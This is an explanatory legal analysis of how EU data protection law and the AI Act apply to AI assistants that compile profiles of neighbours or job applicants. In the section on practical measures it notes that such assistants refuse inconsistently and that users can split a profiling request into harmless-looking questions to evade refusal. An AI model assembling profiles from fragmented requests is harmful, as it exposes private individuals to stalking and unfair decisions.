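Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. For training data, the Board recommends scraping from reliable sources, recording when each item was collected and validating the data before use. A provider could adapt this to live searches by giving the date of every source, comparing each sentence with the page it cites and asking the user which person they mean when two share a name. It could also label inferences, though a wrong guess about the neighbour's income would still be inaccurate personal data. The recruitment firm could check accuracy more easily by showing the applicant the profile before relying on it.

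### Requests from the person profiled

Someone who discovers a profile of themselves can make several kinds of request, and a controller normally has a month to respond.

| Request | What the provider can do for the neighbour | What the recruitment firm can do for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Search stored conversations, memories and logs for the neighbour's name and supply the matching text with its sources | Supply the profile, the recruiter's conversation with the assistant and any notes based on them |
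| Correction (Article 16) | Correct its stored copy and improve how the assistant separates namesakes | Correct its file and tell any employer that received the profile |
| Objection (Article 21) | Stop the assistant from answering questions about the neighbour | Stop using the profile and run no further searches |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete its copy, including anything in the assistant's memory | Delete its own copies and have its processors do the same |

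The right of access includes any available information about where the data came from. For an AI-written profile, that should mean the pages the agent used, not just "the internet". The provider may have trouble finding the right conversations, because a search for the profiled person's name will also find conversations about other people with the same name. Sending those to the profiled person would disclose other people's data.

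The neighbour may also want to know who asked for the profile. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that people can generally learn the identity of the actual recipients of their data, not just the categories of recipient. A chatbot user who receives a profile appears to be a recipient. But under Article 15, the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, and users expect their conversations to be private. The woman checking on her former partner would have good reason to remain anonymous. No court is known to have balanced these interests for a chatbot.

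Correcting a profile has limited effect once somebody has read it. Article 19 therefore requires a controller to tell recipients about a correction or deletion unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A provider that still has the user's account details could tell the user that the profile confused the neighbour with someone else. In a 2022 case about Google, the CJEU required the person who wants a link removed to prove that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and did not expect the search company to investigate. The neighbour could have more trouble proving that an assistant made a false statement, because the assistant may word its answer differently the next day.

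When a controller relies on legitimate interests, a person can object for reasons connected with their own situation. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds that override the objection. A neighbour hiding from a stalker has a strong case, but a mayor who dislikes questions about past contracts has a weak one, because freedom of information is a reason to keep answering them. If a doctor applying for a job objects, the recruitment firm might still justify checking a public register to confirm their licence.

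A successful objection usually entitles the person to have the data erased. The recruitment firm can keep what it needs to defend itself against a legal claim, such as one for discrimination, but that doesn't justify keeping every fact the agent found. An exempt private user can still keep a printout.

### Assessing the risks beforehand

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. It specifically mentions systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with serious effects. Guidelines from 2017 add other signs of high risk, including combined datasets, new technology and vulnerable people. They advise that two such signs usually make an assessment necessary, and an assistant that can profile anyone by name has at least two.

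The provider should assess the search feature before launching it and when it makes changes that increase the risk, such as adding a people-search database or a longer memory. The recruitment firm should assess its general practice of researching applicants, not each search separately. To do that, it needs to know what the provider's filters do, how often they fail and how long the provider keeps conversations. It may have to rely on what the provider tells it for much of this.

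### When the profile is itself the decision

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*, makes it uncertain whether a recruitment firm can avoid this rule by having a recruiter read the profile and send the rejection.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general scoring method, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

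The Court disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score itself therefore affected people significantly, and producing it was a decision under Article 22 if the lender drew "strongly" on it.

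The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not officially made a decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The same gap can arise when a recruiter relies on a compiled profile. The recruiter may not know why the assistant gave more weight to an old lawsuit than to a recent award, and the provider can reply that it didn't reject anyone. If the assistant scores applicants out of ten and the recruiter interviews only those with at least seven, the provider's position is close to SCHUFA's. A descriptive profile without a score or recommendation is further from the facts of that case, though the Court didn't say that a decision must be a number.

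Whether a profile counts as an automated decision depends largely on how the recruiter uses it. A recruiter who checks the sources and interviews the applicant anyway isn't drawing strongly on the profile, while one who rejects people after glancing at a summary probably is. The same profile could therefore be a decision at one firm and background reading at another, and a general-purpose provider may not know how each customer uses it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. A company that sells an agent specifically for ranking applicants would have the most reason to worry.

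*SCHUFA* doesn't settle whether an assistant provider is a controller, because the question before the Court was based on the premise that the agency and the lender were separate controllers. If the provider is only the firm's processor, the firm is responsible for both the profile and the rejection.

The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A provider has no contract with the applicant, and an applicant who fears losing the job can't freely refuse consent. The firm would do better to have each applicant properly considered by someone with the authority to disagree.

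### Explaining the result

When Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it may help to explain how different data would have changed the result. A controller that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

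An explanation to an applicant could begin with the agent's searches, the pages it opened and the facts it kept. It is harder to show how those facts led to a low mark. A language model can write a plausible account of its reasons, but that may not match what produced the mark. The provider could run the assessment again without a disputed fraud conviction and see whether the mark changes. Because an agent can give different answers to the same request, the provider would have to repeat the test several times before attributing the low mark to the conviction. The recruitment firm can't do this without the original material and the same version of the assistant, but it can explain its own part, such as why it chose seven as the cut-off.

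### Practical measures and their limits

An assistant that refuses to profile private individuals avoids most of these problems, but only if it refuses consistently. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini refused consistently only in Google's own research product, and a written instruction to refuse had almost no effect. OpenAI reported better results for GPT-4 but gave no supporting evidence. A user can also split a request into harmless-looking questions about a person's employer, running club and street. A strict rule against profiling private individuals would also stop tenants from checking a landlord.

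An assistant can exclude people-search sites without guessing the user's motives. The Board's draft lists excluding certain sources by default as one measure that can help a company pass the legitimate-interest test for scraping. Excluding people-search sites would probably have kept some home addresses out of Grok's answers in Futurism's test, but an agent can still find addresses in other public documents.

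A suppression list names people whom the assistant must not discuss, usually because they have objected. The list must hold personal data so that the assistant can recognise them. If it contains only names, it also blocks other people with the same names. Adding dates of birth and addresses makes it more precise, but also more dangerous if it leaks, because some of the people on it will be hiding from someone. Scrambling the entries reduces that danger, but they remain personal data as long as the provider can match them to a person. A refusal can also suggest that someone has objected, for example if the assistant answers questions about everyone else in their street.

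The AEPD's measures for an agent's memory include separate compartments, strict retention periods and selective logging. Separate compartments would keep what a recruiter's assistant learned about one applicant from turning up in work for another client, but they would not address an intrusive fact in the original profile.

Deleting conversations quickly limits what a hacker, an employee or a court order can expose. It also removes the evidence the provider or the firm would need to answer an access request, explain a low mark or prove it complied with the law. A controller could delete the text of a profile early and keep a restricted record of the searches and sources for longer. That record would still show that someone had researched the neighbour, so it needs its own deletion date.

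### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to different roles from the GDPR's. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Someone who uses an assistant for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so the Act gives a neighbour no claim against a user who profiles them out of curiosity. Neither role determines who the controller is under the GDPR, though a recruitment firm will often be both deployer and controller.

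*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company supplying the underlying model has separate duties. The paper classifies an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk, so most of the AI Act's requirements apply to it. It doesn't list a general research agent that searches the web and writes reports as high-risk. An ordinary assistant can do both jobs, so its legal category may change with the request.

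Under the AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A recruitment firm could therefore become a provider, without having written any software, if it uses a general-purpose assistant to evaluate applicants and the assistant's provider never intended that use. The Act exempts some recruitment tools that only do minor preparatory work, but not if they carry out profiling as the GDPR defines it.

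For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer must appoint competent people to oversee the system, retain the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. Applicants can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it could help an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading a profile.

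These duties don't apply yet. On 29 June 2026 the EU's member states adopted an amendment delaying them, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, now begin on 2 December 2027, according to European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*. Those for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

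*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act doesn't adequately deal with agents that move personal data between different parts of people's lives. An agent in private use might do this by combining someone's half-marathon time from a running club with their house price from a public register for a next-door neighbour. The Act's high-risk rules wouldn't protect the person profiled, even after December 2027, unless the agent was also meant for a use on the Act's high-risk list.

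### The Digital Omnibus

The June amendment came from the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part of the package, not yet law, would change the GDPR. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to agree its own in February, and only then can the two negotiate a final text (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In *Ranking* (2026), noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had proposed to the package's privacy rules.

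The most disputed change is a new article on legitimate interests and AI. The member states had rejected it in an April draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but their October position includes a version of it. Rudl says it would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, subject to a right to object. noyb, which campaigns against the change, says it would automatically make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. If noyb is right, a provider might no longer have to weigh the neighbour's interests before its assistant searched for that person. If the article covers only training, the present test would still apply to the search.

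The EU's data protection authorities saw no need for a special rule for AI training. They also asked for clearer limits on a proposed exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system incidentally, according to the conference presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. That exception would cover operating AI systems as well as developing them, so a provider could rely on it when an agent came across the neighbour's medical history. The member states have added safeguards to the exception.

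Their position would also change how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests and relax the duty to inform people in some "low risk" situations, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports. A neighbour who suspects that somebody has profiled them usually has no proof, so a provider might more readily call their access request unfounded. A profile containing someone's home address and debts would be hard to describe as low risk. Netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* summarises a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

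For the recruitment firm, the most important change would be to Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the Commission wanted to move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That would undercut the part of *SCHUFA* that treats Article 22 as a prohibition. An early draft from the member states dropped the idea, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but Parliament has yet to take a position and the Commission's version could return in the negotiations.
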